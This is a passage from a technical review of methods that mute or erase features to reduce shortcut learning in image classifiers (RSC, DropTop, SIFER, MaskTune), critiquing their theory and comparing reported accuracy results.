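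The paper says the method scores parameters, which normally means a network's weights. In the code Michalkiewicz and colleagues published, however, the method scores units in the outputs of the network's blocks, the four groups of layers that make up most of a ResNet. All the images in a batch share one mask, whereas RSC makes a separate mask for each image. Squaring the mean removes its sign, so a unit that consistently raises the loss can score as highly as one that consistently lowers it. RSC keeps the sign and mutes only the units with the most positive gradients.

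The reason for using this ratio comes from earlier work on ordinary generalization. Let R be the expected fall in the loss on new data after one training step, divided by the expected fall on the training data. For small steps,

R = 1 − (1/n) × Σ over j of W_j / (r_j + 1/n),

where n is the number of training examples, r_j is the ratio of parameter j, and W_j is that parameter's share of the fall in the training loss. The shares add up to 1. With 100 examples and a ratio of 1 for every parameter, R is 0.99, so a step helps almost as much on new data as on the training data. With a ratio of 0.01, R is only 0.5.

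Michalkiewicz and colleagues mute the units with the highest ratios to raise the network's average ratio. They found that the average was higher than in ordinary training for part of the run, but the difference became negligible once both networks had converged. The formula assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no guarantee for a network that trains on photos and then classifies sketches.

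To separate the score from the rest of the method, they tried three ways of choosing units in four kinds of dropout. One of these, DropBlock, mutes square patches of a feature map. Accuracy on PACS was as follows:

| What the method mutes | Random | Highest gradient | Highest signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units (dropout) | 79.88% | 83.01% | 83.96% |
| Square patches (DropBlock) | 79.2% | 83.15% | 84.43% |
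| Whole channels (spatial dropout) | 80.65% | 83.22% | 83.31% |
| Positions or channels (RSC) | 81.73% | 83.90% | 84.38% |

Choosing the features to mute by highest gradient instead of at random adds between 2.2 and 4.0 points, a large improvement that appears in every row. Using the signal-to-noise ratio instead of the gradient adds another 0.1 to 1.3 points, but this gain is much less certain because it is often smaller than the variation between Schmidt's runs of RSC.

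The full method uses DropBlock with 3 × 3 patches and a separate drop rate for each of the four blocks. Michalkiewicz and colleagues first searched for the best rates by trying six values per block, or 1,296 combinations. The best combination muted nothing in the first two blocks and used rates of 0.2 in the third and 0.4 in the fourth, which raised accuracy from 84.43 to 85.37 percent. The best rates differed by block, which may explain why RSC did worse when Huang and colleagues added an earlier layer, since they used the same drop percentage in both layers.

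Such a search is impractical for most purposes, so the final version learns the rates during training. At each step, it divides the batch into a random subset and the images whose outputs differ most from those of the subset, which stand in for an unfamiliar domain. The method makes a trial update on the random subset with features muted, then measures the loss on the dissimilar images. It adjusts the weights, the learning rates and the drop rates to lower a weighted sum of the two losses. Gradient descent cannot adjust a yes-or-no decision to mute a unit, so the method replaces that decision with a factor that varies smoothly with the drop rate.

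Learned rates gave an accuracy of 85.84 percent, slightly higher than the search. They can do better than any fixed combination because they change during training. The choice of units still matters, since Michalkiewicz and colleagues got only 81.08 percent when they kept the learned rates but removed the signal-to-noise score. The newer method also beat RSC when they trained the networks from scratch instead of starting from weights trained on ImageNet, reaching 70.23 percent, compared with 67.72 percent for RSC and 65.20 percent for ERM.

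The newer method lacks much of RSC's simplicity. It mutes units throughout the network, so it cannot reuse the features from the first forward pass. Even without learned rates, each step needs two forward passes through the whole network and an additional backward pass through most of it. Learning the rates adds the trial update and the second loss. The user then no longer has to choose a drop percentage, but still has to set the size of the patches, the division of the batch and the balance between the two losses.

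## What the theory behind self-challenging proves

*Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* proves two results about RSC. Corollary 1 is a generalization bound, which limits how far a classifier's performance on new data can differ from its performance in training. The limit is tighter when the classifier has a smaller loss gap, the difference between its loss with its top features muted and its loss with all features present. According to Corollary 2, RSC shrinks this gap at every training step. Neither result establishes that a network trained with RSC will do well on a new domain, but together they give some guidance on how much to mute.

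### Symbols and assumptions

Huang and colleagues fix the feature extractor and study only the classifier on top, so the features z play the role of the data.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S, D | the training distribution and the new one |
| θ | a hypothesis, meaning one setting of the classifier's weights |
| Θ_RSC | the set of hypotheses that RSC chooses from, \|Θ_RSC\| in number |
| L(θ; D) | the expected loss of θ on D |
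| θ̂ | the classifier that RSC learns from n training examples |
| θ* | the best hypothesis in Θ_RSC for S |
| z̃ | the features z after muting |
| ξ(p) | the largest loss gap allowed for θ* at drop percentage p |
| δ | the probability that the bound fails |

The first three assumptions support Corollary 1, and the last two support Corollary 2:

- A1: The number of hypotheses is finite, there are two classes, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one (zero-one loss).
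- A2: One hypothesis is the best in every domain. The true concept of a cat, for example, is the same in any collection of images.
- A3: Every domain is a perturbed version of a distribution O, in which the core features have their usual values and all other features are zero. Averaged over all domains, the features have the same mean as in O.
- A4: Muting the top features raises the loss at the current step.
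- A5: The learning rate η is so small that terms in η² are negligible.

The published proofs appear to call A3 "A4" and A5 "A6".

A3 requires separate features for the core and for everything else. In the paper's example, ears, paws and fur belong to the core, and sitting by a window does not.

### Corollary 1

Suppose that muting changes the loss of θ* by at most ξ(p). The proof then leads to this bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

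|L(θ̂; S) − L(θ*; D)| ≤ (2ξ(p) + 1) × √( log(2|Θ_RSC| / δ) / 2n )

If ξ(p) is zero, the right side is the ordinary bound for new data from the training distribution. Zero-one loss lies between 0 and 1, so ξ(p) cannot exceed 1 and the first factor is between 1 and 3.

The proof splits the left side into a sampling error, |L(θ̂; S) − L(θ*; S)|, and a shift between domains, |L(θ*; S) − L(θ*; D)|. It uses A3 to limit the shift:

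|L(θ*; S) − L(θ*; D)| ≤ 2 |L(θ*; S) − L(θ*; O)| ≤ 2ξ(p)

The sum of the two errors can therefore range over an interval of length 2ξ(p) + 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent numbers strays from its expected value, gives

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε² / (2ξ(p) + 1)² )

for one hypothesis. Multiplying by |Θ_RSC| covers all of them, and setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

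### What the bound leaves out

The left side of the corollary does not include L(θ̂; D), the trained classifier's error on the new domain, which is the quantity of interest. The corollary instead compares that classifier's error on the training distribution with the error of a different hypothesis, θ*, on the new domain. The last step of the proof is invalid because it needs the condition on the loss gap to hold for every hypothesis, and the condition applies only to θ*. If the step were valid, it would fix this problem, because it covers every hypothesis, including the trained one.

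The limit on the shift also fails, even for θ*. After ten steps of ordinary training, colour has the larger weight in the colour-and-shape classifier. If RSC mutes colour, the margin stays positive and the classifier still gets every training image right, so the gap is zero under zero-one loss. But in a new domain of only white bears and dark swans, the unmuted classifier gets every image wrong.

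This example satisfies A1 to A3 if both classes are equally common. Suppose the only other hypothesis uses shape alone. Neither hypothesis makes any training errors, so either can count as θ*. With 1,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.05, but the left side is 1 for the colour-heavy hypothesis. Corollary 1 is therefore false as stated. The error in the proof is in using O to limit the error on D. Colour is absent in O, so shape decides the prediction, but in the new domain colour is present and points to the wrong class, which is worse than having no colour.

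A3 can't prevent this because it concerns the average over domains. Huang and colleagues give the example of domains spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with the training set drawn from the lower half and the test set from the upper half. The average over both halves is 0.5, but adding more training samples from the lower half will not bring their mean to 0.5. Using Hoeffding's inequality here treats the shift as if it averaged out over n examples. A shift between two particular domains should appear as a separate term that does not shrink as n grows.

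The bound's numerical value would be of little use for a real network anyway. If the roughly 3,600 classifier weights in ResNet-18 are 32-bit numbers, the bound is about 2 with all 9,991 PACS images and no loss gap, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Many generalization bounds have this weakness and can still show which quantities matter.

### Bounds on the right quantity

Theorists have bounded the trained model's own error on a new domain. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) gives the best-known result, which Ben-David and colleagues proved, in this form:

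ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + λ + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)|

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of model h on the training and new domains, h* is the model with the lowest combined error on both, and λ is that combined error. The terms with two arguments are the rates at which h and h* disagree. If h* is always right, λ is zero and disagreeing with h* is the same as being wrong. The bound then becomes ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + |ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)|, which is true of any two numbers, so it is uninformative even though it bounds the right quantity, the error on the new domain.

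*Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include three of the four people behind RSC, proves a more useful theorem. It bounds the error on the new domain by the training error, the usual sampling term and c(θ), the share of training examples that the model gets right but would get wrong if the spurious features took some other value. For the colour-heavy classifier, c(θ) is 1 because a change of colour can reverse every prediction, so the theorem correctly offers no guarantee. For a classifier that uses only shape, c(θ) is 0.

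Calculating c(θ) requires knowing which features are spurious, and RSC does not use that knowledge. Wang and colleagues remark that the problem may not be solvable in general without it. If colour and shape both predict every training label, the training data are the same whether people want to classify by colour or by shape, so a method cannot use those data alone to determine which feature to remove.

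### Corollary 2

The second result concerns the training loss, summed over a batch. Write h(z) for this loss with all features and h(z̃) for the loss with muted features. By A4, h(z̃) = γ h(z) for some γ greater than 1. The measured loss gap is

Γ = h(z̃) − h(z).

RSC moves the weights by −η g̃, where g̃ is the gradient of the muted loss. Because of A5, a first-order approximation is enough, and the muted loss falls by η‖g̃‖². The full loss falls by η times the product of its own gradient with g̃. If γ stays constant as the weights change, the gradient of the full loss is g̃/γ, so the full loss falls by only η‖g̃‖²/γ. Subtracting one fall from the other gives Corollary 2:

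Γ after the step = Γ before the step − (1 − 1/γ) η‖g̃‖²

The proof depends on the ratio γ being constant. When γ varies with the weights, differentiating h(z̃) = γ h(z) produces a second term, h(z) times the gradient of γ, which the proof omits. Without this simplification, the gap shrinks only if the product of the two gradients is smaller than ‖g̃‖².

That condition often seems likely to hold. In the colour-and-shape classifier after ten steps, γ is about 29. One step with colour muted and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the gap by 0.0047, whether calculated from the formula or by recomputing both losses. But if γ is constant, the result explains little of what it was supposed to explain. The gap then equals (1 − 1/γ) times the muted loss, so it falls simply because gradient descent lowers that loss. A network could satisfy Corollary 2 while its relative dependence on the muted features stayed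 the same.

The corollary also covers only a single step, with one batch and one mask. At the next step, RSC draws new images and chooses a new mask to do as much harm as possible, so the gap can rise again. Under the recommended settings, most images in a batch keep all their features, and training on those images can widen the gap. In the two-input example, the first ordinary step raises the gap from 0 to 0.52.

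Corollary 1 assumes zero-one loss, which has no useful gradient, while Corollary 2 needs a smooth loss, such as the cross-entropy that RSC minimizes. The difference matters for the colour-heavy classifier, where the gap is zero under zero-one loss and 0.56 under the smooth loss.

### What a small gap means

A small gap means the classifier loses little when RSC mutes its top features. One possible reason, and the intended one, is that the network has learned core features that are sufficient without the muted ones.

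The gap between the loss with and without muting can also shrink because the network has copied the shortcut into more channels. Suppose grass supplies a margin of 6, divided equally among 100 of the 512 channels in ResNet-18. With a drop percentage of 33.3, RSC can mute all 100, which raises the logistic loss from almost 0 to 0.69. If 300 channels share the same margin, muting 171 of them leaves a margin of 2.58 and a loss of only 0.07. The gap is nine tenths smaller, but the network has learned nothing about cows. The theory barely addresses this case because it holds the feature extractor fixed, whereas RSC also trains the extractor, which can make new copies.

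Research on random dropout makes copying plausible. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) proves that in linear networks with one hidden layer, the product of the sizes of incoming and outgoing weights is the same for every hidden unit at the optimum under dropout. Dropout also favours weight matrices of low rank, in which many units combine only a few distinct patterns. In small nonlinear networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. It suggests that redundant copies use up capacity, which fits the finding that wider networks lost fewer features. RSC chooses its units differently, so whether it leads to copying needs to be tested directly on networks trained with it.

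The gap can also shrink because all the losses approach zero. Between steps 10 and 1,000 of ordinary training, the gap in the colour-and-shape classifier falls from 0.56 to 0.48, although colour's share of the margin stays the same.

These explanations are hard to separate with the available measurements. Huang and colleagues found that Γ falls during training on PACS. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found the same over 30 epochs, for both RSC and their own method, and interpret a smaller gap as a sign of better generalization. Despite the simplifications in Corollary 2, the plots show that the classifiers became less sensitive to muting in absolute terms, but not which features replaced the muted ones or whether those features work in another domain. An ERM curve would help show how much of the fall comes from muting, and plotting the ratio γ would help distinguish lower dependence from lower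 overall loss.

### A guide to the drop percentage

The theory is more useful as a guide to choosing p. Muting more features usually raises the muted loss and therefore γ, which makes the gap shrink faster in Corollary 2. But it also increases ξ(p), which loosens the bound in Corollary 1. This tradeoff suggests choosing an intermediate value, which is consistent with the peak at one third on PACS, although the corollaries do not predict where the peak should be.

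In *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) later built a method on RSC and searched only drop rates between 10 and 40 percent. They report that RSC could barely learn anything useful when it dropped 50 percent of the features. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since RSC still beat the baseline at 50 percent in the original PACS experiments. The benchmark they were discussing could also apply ordinary dropout of up to 50 percent, which may have contributed to the failure.

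The same paper describes RSC as training against the worst mask:

minimize over θ the average over images of max over m of loss(classifier(m × z), y),

where m mutes a share p of the features. This leads to a simpler argument for RSC than either corollary. If the loss is low under the worst mask, it is low under every mask of that size. One of those masks removes the shortcut completely, provided that no more than a share p of the units carry it. The network must then have learned another way to classify the training images.

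In ResNet-18 with a drop percentage of 33.3, the argument applies to a shortcut carried by at most 171 channels, so it doesn't cover one copied into 300. RSC also only approximates the worst mask, and it mutes features in only some of the images. Even an exact version of RSC would not guarantee that the other rule relies on core features, or that it would outweigh the shortcut in a domain where the two disagree.

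## Adjusting what is suppressed during training

RSC mutes the same percentage of features whether the network relies on a shortcut or on core features. A percentage large enough to remove a shortcut can remove useful features too. Three later methods adjust the suppression to what the network has learned. DropTop changes how much it mutes as training proceeds, SIFER erases the label information that early layers provide, and MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a trained network used.

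### DropTop

*Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduces DropTop, which is designed for networks that learn from a stream of tasks, each with new classes. The network sees each image once, unless a small memory buffer stores it. Training mixes new images with stored ones so that the network doesn't forget earlier classes.

A shortcut can do harm in two ways in this setting. A network that first learns to tell dogs from birds can recognize birds by the sky behind them. When a later task adds aircraft, the sky is no longer enough to identify a bird. The network starts the new task with an unhelpful feature, and it may also start labeling the old birds as aircraft.

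DropTop scores each position in an image by combining two feature maps. The first layer's map has fine detail, such as the edges of objects, while the last layer's map is coarser but responds to more meaningful parts. DropTop enlarges the last map to the height and width of the first, multiplies the two, and averages over the channels:

A = mean over channels of (F_first × enlarge(F_last)).

A position scores highly only if it is active in both maps. Activations of 2 and 3 give a score of 6, while 5 and 0.5 give 2.5. The formula does not specify how to combine maps with different numbers of channels. In ResNet-18, the first map has 64 channels and the last has 512, and enlarging the map does not change that.

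The mask is 0 for the κ percent of positions with the highest scores and 1 for the rest. DropTop multiplies the first layer's map by this mask, so the muting affects every later layer. FocusedDropout keeps strongly active positions because Xie and colleagues take them to be the object, whereas DropTop removes them as likely shortcuts. The scores don't show whether a position contains the object, such as a cow, or a shortcut, such as grass. Kim and colleagues accept that the top positions contain both, and they adjust κ to limit the loss of object features.

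### How DropTop changes the percentage

Each class has its own κ. Suppose it is currently 4 percent for birds. Training alternates every three steps between 3.6 percent (4 × 0.9) and 4.4 percent (4 / 0.9). At the end of each three-step period, DropTop records how much the loss has fallen on the birds in the memory buffer. Once it has ten records for each percentage, it uses a t-test to check whether their averages differ by more than chance would explain. If the loss fell significantly more with one percentage, κ moves to that percentage. Otherwise κ stays at 4 percent.

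Each decision takes 60 steps. A task in Split CIFAR-10, one of the test streams, has 10,000 images, or about 312 batches of 32, which is enough for five decisions. During a task, κ can therefore fall from 5 percent to no lower than about 3 percent.

In the ResNet-18 experiments, DropTop always mutes 5 percent of positions in total. If the targeted share κ is 3 percent, DropTop mutes another 2 percent at random, because a changing total could make training unstable. κ therefore can't exceed 5 percent, which is also its starting value for three of the five methods that Kim and colleagues combined with DropTop in these experiments. For those three, the rule can only lower κ and later raise it back to 5 percent.

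In a feature map of 32 × 32 positions, 5 percent is only 51 of 1,024. If grass covers half the image, at least 461 of its 512 positions remain. DropTop can therefore weaken a background shortcut but is unlikely to remove it in any one step. Suppressing more didn't help, as accuracy began to fall when the total exceeded 7.5 percent.

### Results with DropTop

Kim and colleagues added DropTop to five replay methods (ER, DER++, MIR, GSS and ASER), which differ mainly in how they choose or use stored images. They also added it to L2P and DualPrompt, which adapt a pretrained vision transformer. They trained the models on Split CIFAR-10 and Split CIFAR-100, each with five tasks, and Split ImageNet-9, with four tasks of two classes each. Two other test sets change the ImageNet-9 images to remove a likely shortcut. OnlyFG removes the background, and Stylized replaces the local texture.

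The best published results are a 10.4 percent relative gain in accuracy and a 63.2 percent relative reduction in forgetting, which is the accuracy lost on earlier tasks by the end of the stream. The accuracy result is for MIR on OnlyFG, which rose 3.3 points, from 32.1 to 35.4 percent. The forgetting result is for DualPrompt on Split ImageNet-9, where forgetting fell from 9.9 to 3.7 points but accuracy rose only from 96.1 to 97.5 percent. The largest accuracy gain in points was for ER on Split CIFAR-10, from 55.4 to 61.0 percent.

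Across the five replay methods and all the test sets, the average relative improvement was 5.3 percent in accuracy and 6.5 percent in forgetting. But ER's forgetting on OnlyFG rose from 45.0 to 47.8 points, and DualPrompt's accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell from 83.2 to 82.7 percent.

Kim and colleagues also tested versions of DropTop with parts removed. The first row below averages the main results without DropTop, and the other rows are their own averages over the five replay methods:

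| Muting | Ordinary test images | OnlyFG and Stylized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| Random positions | 39.9% | 33.6% |
| Top positions, last layer's map only | 39.8% | 33.7% |
| Top positions, both maps, fixed percentage | 40.9% | 35.8% |
| Full DropTop | 41.7% | 36.4% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing positions with both maps. Random muting barely improves accuracy on ordinary images and lowers it when the background or texture is missing, so the benefit is not just the general effect of dropout. Adjusting κ adds 0.8 points on ordinary images and 0.6 on the altered ones. This gain is less consistent, since MIR did better with a fixed percentage on both kinds of image, and DER++ did better with one on the altered images.

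Memory is scarce in this setting, and DropTop added only about 1 percent to ER's memory use on Split ImageNet-9. It lengthened training from 42.6 to 49.3 minutes. DropTop limits its overhead by trying both values of κ on a single network, although training with one value could affect the results for the other. A version with a separate network for each value made the same adjustment as the original 82 percent of the time and reached 61.5 percent accuracy on Split CIFAR-10, compared with 61.0 percent for the original.

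No independent re-test of DropTop seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) comes closest. It adds a patch as a known shortcut in a stream of tasks and tests five methods, including DER++ but not DropTop.

### Can a fall in training loss reveal a shortcut?

DropTop's rule assumes that the loss falls faster when the muted positions contain more of the shortcut. The colour-and-shape classifier gives a simple way to check this. Mute one input for a single training step, restore it, and measure how much the loss has fallen with both inputs present:

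| Input muted for one step | Fall in loss, first step | Fall in loss, eleventh step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.00165 |
| Shape | 0.57 | 0.00193 |
| Colour | 0.06 | 0.00211 |

At the first step, muting colour is a bad choice, because colour is the quickest way to lower the loss. By the eleventh step, muting colour lowers the loss the most, because it makes the correction to the shape weight much larger. A rule that chose what to mute by its effect on the loss would leave colour alone at first and mute it once colour dominated, which is the right behaviour if colour is spurious.

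But every number in the table would be the same if shape were the spurious feature instead. A fall in training loss can show that one feature is keeping the network from using another, but not which of them will still predict the label in new images.

Later tasks in a stream can reveal that some features are spurious. Once aircraft arrive, the buffer contains both birds and aircraft against the sky, so relying on the sky to identify birds increases the training loss. If a background appears with only one class across all tasks, the loss never penalizes relying on it. DropTop can then respond to the background's dominance but has no evidence that it is spurious.

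Other training signals also depend on having examples where the shortcut fails. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, predicted the label from a network's early layers and found that confident mistakes there identify the images on which a shortcut fails. If the shortcut gives the right label for every training image, it produces no such mistakes.

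### SIFER, the feature sieve

Earlier that year, two of the same researchers had proposed erasing information that can be read from a network's early layers, in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023). Their method, SIFER, is based on the assumption that networks compute simple features in their early layers, which then spread through the later layers and prevent more complex features from developing. SIFER attaches a small side network to an intermediate layer and alternates between two steps.

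In the first step, SIFER trains the main network and the side network to predict the label y by minimizing

α₁ CE(main prediction, y) + α₂ CE(side prediction, y),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and α₁ and α₂ are weights. The gradient of the second term stops at the side network. The side network can therefore learn to read features that the early layers already compute, but it can't cause them to compute new ones.

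The second step reverses the aim. SIFER freezes the side network and the later layers, then changes the early layers to make the side network's prediction uniform. With n classes and side predictions s₁ to sₙ, the forgetting loss is

L_forget = −(1/n) × Σ over c of log s_c.

With two classes, a side prediction of 99 and 1 percent gives a loss of 2.31. An even split gives the minimum, 0.69. The core of the method is again short:

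```
for step, (x, y) in enumerate(batches):
    h = early(x)
    loss = a1 * CE(late(h), y) + a2 * CE(side(stop_gradient(h)), y)
    update(early, late, side, loss)
    if step % F == 0:
        forget = a3 * CE(side(early(x)), uniform)
        update(early, forget)
```

The erasing step is rare. In the experiments on photographs, SIFER erased features once every 30 to 70 batches.

Muting a unit leaves the weights that produce it unchanged. SIFER changes those weights, so it doesn't need to find every unit that carries a shortcut. If 300 channels carry grass and the side network can read it from any of them, the forgetting loss affects all 300. The position and depth of the side network determine which features SIFER can remove. It can miss a spurious feature that takes many layers to compute and remove a core feature that is available early. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature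 may sometimes be the best one.

A uniform side prediction does not prove that a feature has been removed. The side network is frozen during the erasing step, so the early layers could satisfy the loss by encoding the feature in a form that the side network can't decode. Alternating between erasing and training the side network makes this harder, because the side network can soon learn the new encoding.

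Tiwari and Shenoy checked what remained by measuring decodability, which is how accurately a simple linear classifier can read a feature from a layer of a frozen network. On the images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, the photograph's class was partly decodable in the earlier layers of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM, but much less so in the later layers, where the digit dominated. SIFER made the digit harder to decode and the photograph easier to decode in the upper layers. On CelebA, gender was easier to decode than hair colour under ERM, while SIFER suppressed gender in the upper layers and strengthened hair colour. Decodability measures what information a layer contains, but not how much the final prediction depends on it.

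### The validation set chooses the feature

SIFER's settings are the side network's position and depth, the interval between erasing steps, and the weights of the losses. The first three alone have 243 combinations. Tiwari and Shenoy chose among settings by accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled images that the network does not train on. In their most informative experiment, they changed only this validation set.

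Tiwari and Shenoy used two datasets in which two features each predict the label perfectly in training. In one, every zero is red and every one is green. The other, CIFAR-MNIST, pairs digits with photographs. To make SIFER rely on one feature, they randomized the other in the validation images and picked the settings that scored best, leaving the training images unchanged.

The published table labels its columns only "SR" and "CR". The discussion implies that these mean accuracy with the simple or the complex feature randomized, which gives the accuracy that each network gets from the remaining feature:

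| Dataset | Feature that validation favours | Method | From complex feature | From simple feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit (complex) | SIFER | 99.54% | 58.14% |
| | | ERM | 56.96% | 92.21% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour (simple) | SIFER | 52.44% | 99.64% |
| | | ERM | 49.20% | 96.27% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph (complex) | SIFER | 62.37% | 48.93% |
| | | ERM | 58.14% | 100% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit (simple) | SIFER | 47.17% | 99.83% |
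| | | ERM | 49.20% | 100% |

SIFER's results on Colored MNIST depend on the validation set. SIFER recognizes digits almost perfectly when the validation set favours the digit, but its accuracy when predicting from the digit falls to 52.44 percent, close to chance, when the set favours colour. ERM relies mainly on colour in both cases.

Tiwari and Shenoy present this as controllability, and being able to steer a network with a small set of carefully checked images is useful. But they also write that SIFER suppresses the simple feature without prior knowledge of which feature is simple. The experiment shows that this knowledge can enter through the validation set. SIFER can produce networks that use colour and networks that use digits, and the validation set determines which one to keep. A person supplies the single bit of information needed to choose between the two features by deciding which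 one to randomize.

The result on CIFAR-MNIST is much weaker. When validation favours the photograph, SIFER's accuracy from the photograph is only 62.37 percent, about four points higher than ERM's. Shah and colleagues found that a network can learn the photographs well when the digits give no help. SIFER's accuracy from the digit fell to chance, so it erased the shortcut without learning much to replace it. Validation could not correct this, because it only selects among the networks that training produces.

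*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of why the training data cannot determine the choice. If every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, the labels fit both the task of classifying birds and the task of classifying backgrounds.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several environments, such as photographs from different places. It proves for a linear model that if the spurious features behave the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the features whose link with the label is stable. A few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

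An ordinary validation set usually comes from the same source as the training images, so it contains the same shortcut. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) shows that validating on such a set can favour a network that relies on the shortcut. If 98 percent of cows stand on grass in both sets, a network that uses the grass gets 98 percent of the cows right in validation. A network that is starting to rely less on grass may temporarily do worse on these images before it has fully learned the cows' shape. Choosing the network with the best average accuracy, or stopping training when that accuracy falls, would then reject the network that is improving on cows that aren't on grass.

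In *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2024) include no forgetting as an option in their search, so they expect to find settings at least as good as ordinary training. That expectation is reasonable for images like those in the validation set, but it may not hold for images in which the shortcut fails.

### SIFER on photographs

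The results on photographs are easier to interpret beside the validation images behind them. BAR is a dataset of six human actions with typical backgrounds, such as climbing on rock, and its test images show the same actions elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ImageNet classifiers got wrong. For CelebA, the table gives accuracy on the images that break the link between gender and hair colour:

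| Test set | Validation images that break the shortcut | ERM | SIFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | None | 35.32% | 65.75% |
| BAR | All | 51.85% | 72.08% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 52.52% | 88.04% |
| NICO | 10% | 75.87% | 86.20% |
| ImageNet-A | None | 24.9% | 39.98% |

SIFER is more accurate than ERM in every row, even when no validation image breaks the shortcut, so its design must itself provide some useful guidance. A plausible reason is that backgrounds and textures in these datasets are easier to compute than the objects and actions, so erasing early features happens to remove the right ones. In the two BAR rows, having validation images that break the shortcut raises accuracy by 16.5 points for ERM and 6.3 for SIFER.

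The size of SIFER's gain on BAR is uncertain. SIFER started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and a pretrained network may already have features useful for recognizing actions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also started ERM from pretrained ResNet-18 weights and got 56.93 percent on BAR when they chose settings by ordinary validation accuracy. If the set-ups are comparable, SIFER's gain is about 9 points instead of 30. The strongest competitor in SIFER's own comparison, an ensemble that used the larger ResNet-50, reached 64.40 percent.

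On CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy chose SIFER's settings by averaging validation accuracy over the groups formed by hair colour and gender. This requires labels for the spurious feature, gender, on the validation images, although SIFER doesn't use them for training. SIFER's accuracy on the exceptions was 0.8 points above that of LWBC, a method that gives more weight to images a committee of classifiers gets wrong.

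The results on ImageNet-A are better evidence that SIFER can help without such guidance. The networks trained on ImageNet-9, and the validation set contained no images chosen to break the shortcut. SIFER scored 4 percentage points higher than LWBC, the previous best method, but still got three in five images wrong.

As with DropTop, no independent re-test of SIFER seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) points out that many methods still need validation images labelled for the spurious feature, which may not be available in practice. Images that break the link between the spurious feature and the class are useful when they exist. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a planted marker could change 33.5 percent of predictions before further training on relevant counterexamples, and about 10 percent afterwards.

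### MaskTune

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) applies suppression after ordinary training has finished. It uses the trained network's gradients and activations to make a heat map of the regions that contributed most to its prediction for each training image. It hides the hottest regions, then trains the same network on the masked images for one pass through the data at a low learning rate, because a high rate or more passes made the network forget what it had learned.

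MaskTune masks the pixels whose heat-map values are more than two standard deviations above the image's mean, so the threshold adapts to each image. The mask would cover about 2 percent of the image if the values followed a bell curve, and it can't cover more than 20 percent under any distribution. The method therefore suits small, local shortcuts. In one test, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put a blue square in the corner of most images of the digits 0 to 4, and MaskTune shifted the network's attention from the square to the digits. But a field of grass that fills half a photograph would remain mostly visible.

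MaskTune hides the regions the network used, whether or not they are spurious, as the paper acknowledges. The aim is to make the network rely on a broader set of features, some of which may still be spurious. The paper proves that if training always finds the simplest rule that fits the data, the rule it finds after masking is at least as complex as the one it found before. A more complex rule can also be a shortcut, so the proof does not guarantee that the network stops relying on spurious features.

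Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues mainly measure worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any combination of label and spurious feature. On CelebA, MaskTune raised it from 47.2 to 78.0 percent, while average accuracy fell from 95.6 to 91.3 percent. On Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds on land and water backgrounds, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8 to 86.4 percent. Before that test, the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed images with extra birds. Those corrections alone raised ERM from a published 60 percent to 80.8 percent, a much larger gain than MaskTune's.

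Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later re-tested MaskTune and chose its threshold by average validation accuracy, as someone unaware of the shortcut would have to do. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, for the photographs and 15 percent of CelebA's training images. The figures are worst-group accuracies, except for BAR and CUB, where they are for the worst class:

| Task | ERM | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
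| Coloured digits, even or odd | 55.98% | 72.82% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 46.97% | 13.94% |
| Waterbirds | 44.86% | 35.67% |
| CelebA | 34.81% | 37.04% |
| BAR | 29.56% | 17.61% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 16.67% | 10.00% |

MaskTune did worse than ERM on four of the six tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the worse results on the ten digits and BAR to masks that removed relevant features. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels in a coloured digit, so a mask can't hide one without hiding the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because MaskTune helped with even and odd digits, where colour and shape also overlap.

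The choice of threshold explains much of the result on Waterbirds. The threshold with the best validation accuracy gave only 35.67 percent. The average across all thresholds tested was 46.77 percent, and the best would have given about 54 percent, well above ERM. As with SIFER, the method could produce a network that relied less on the background, but choosing by accuracy on ordinary validation images did not find it.

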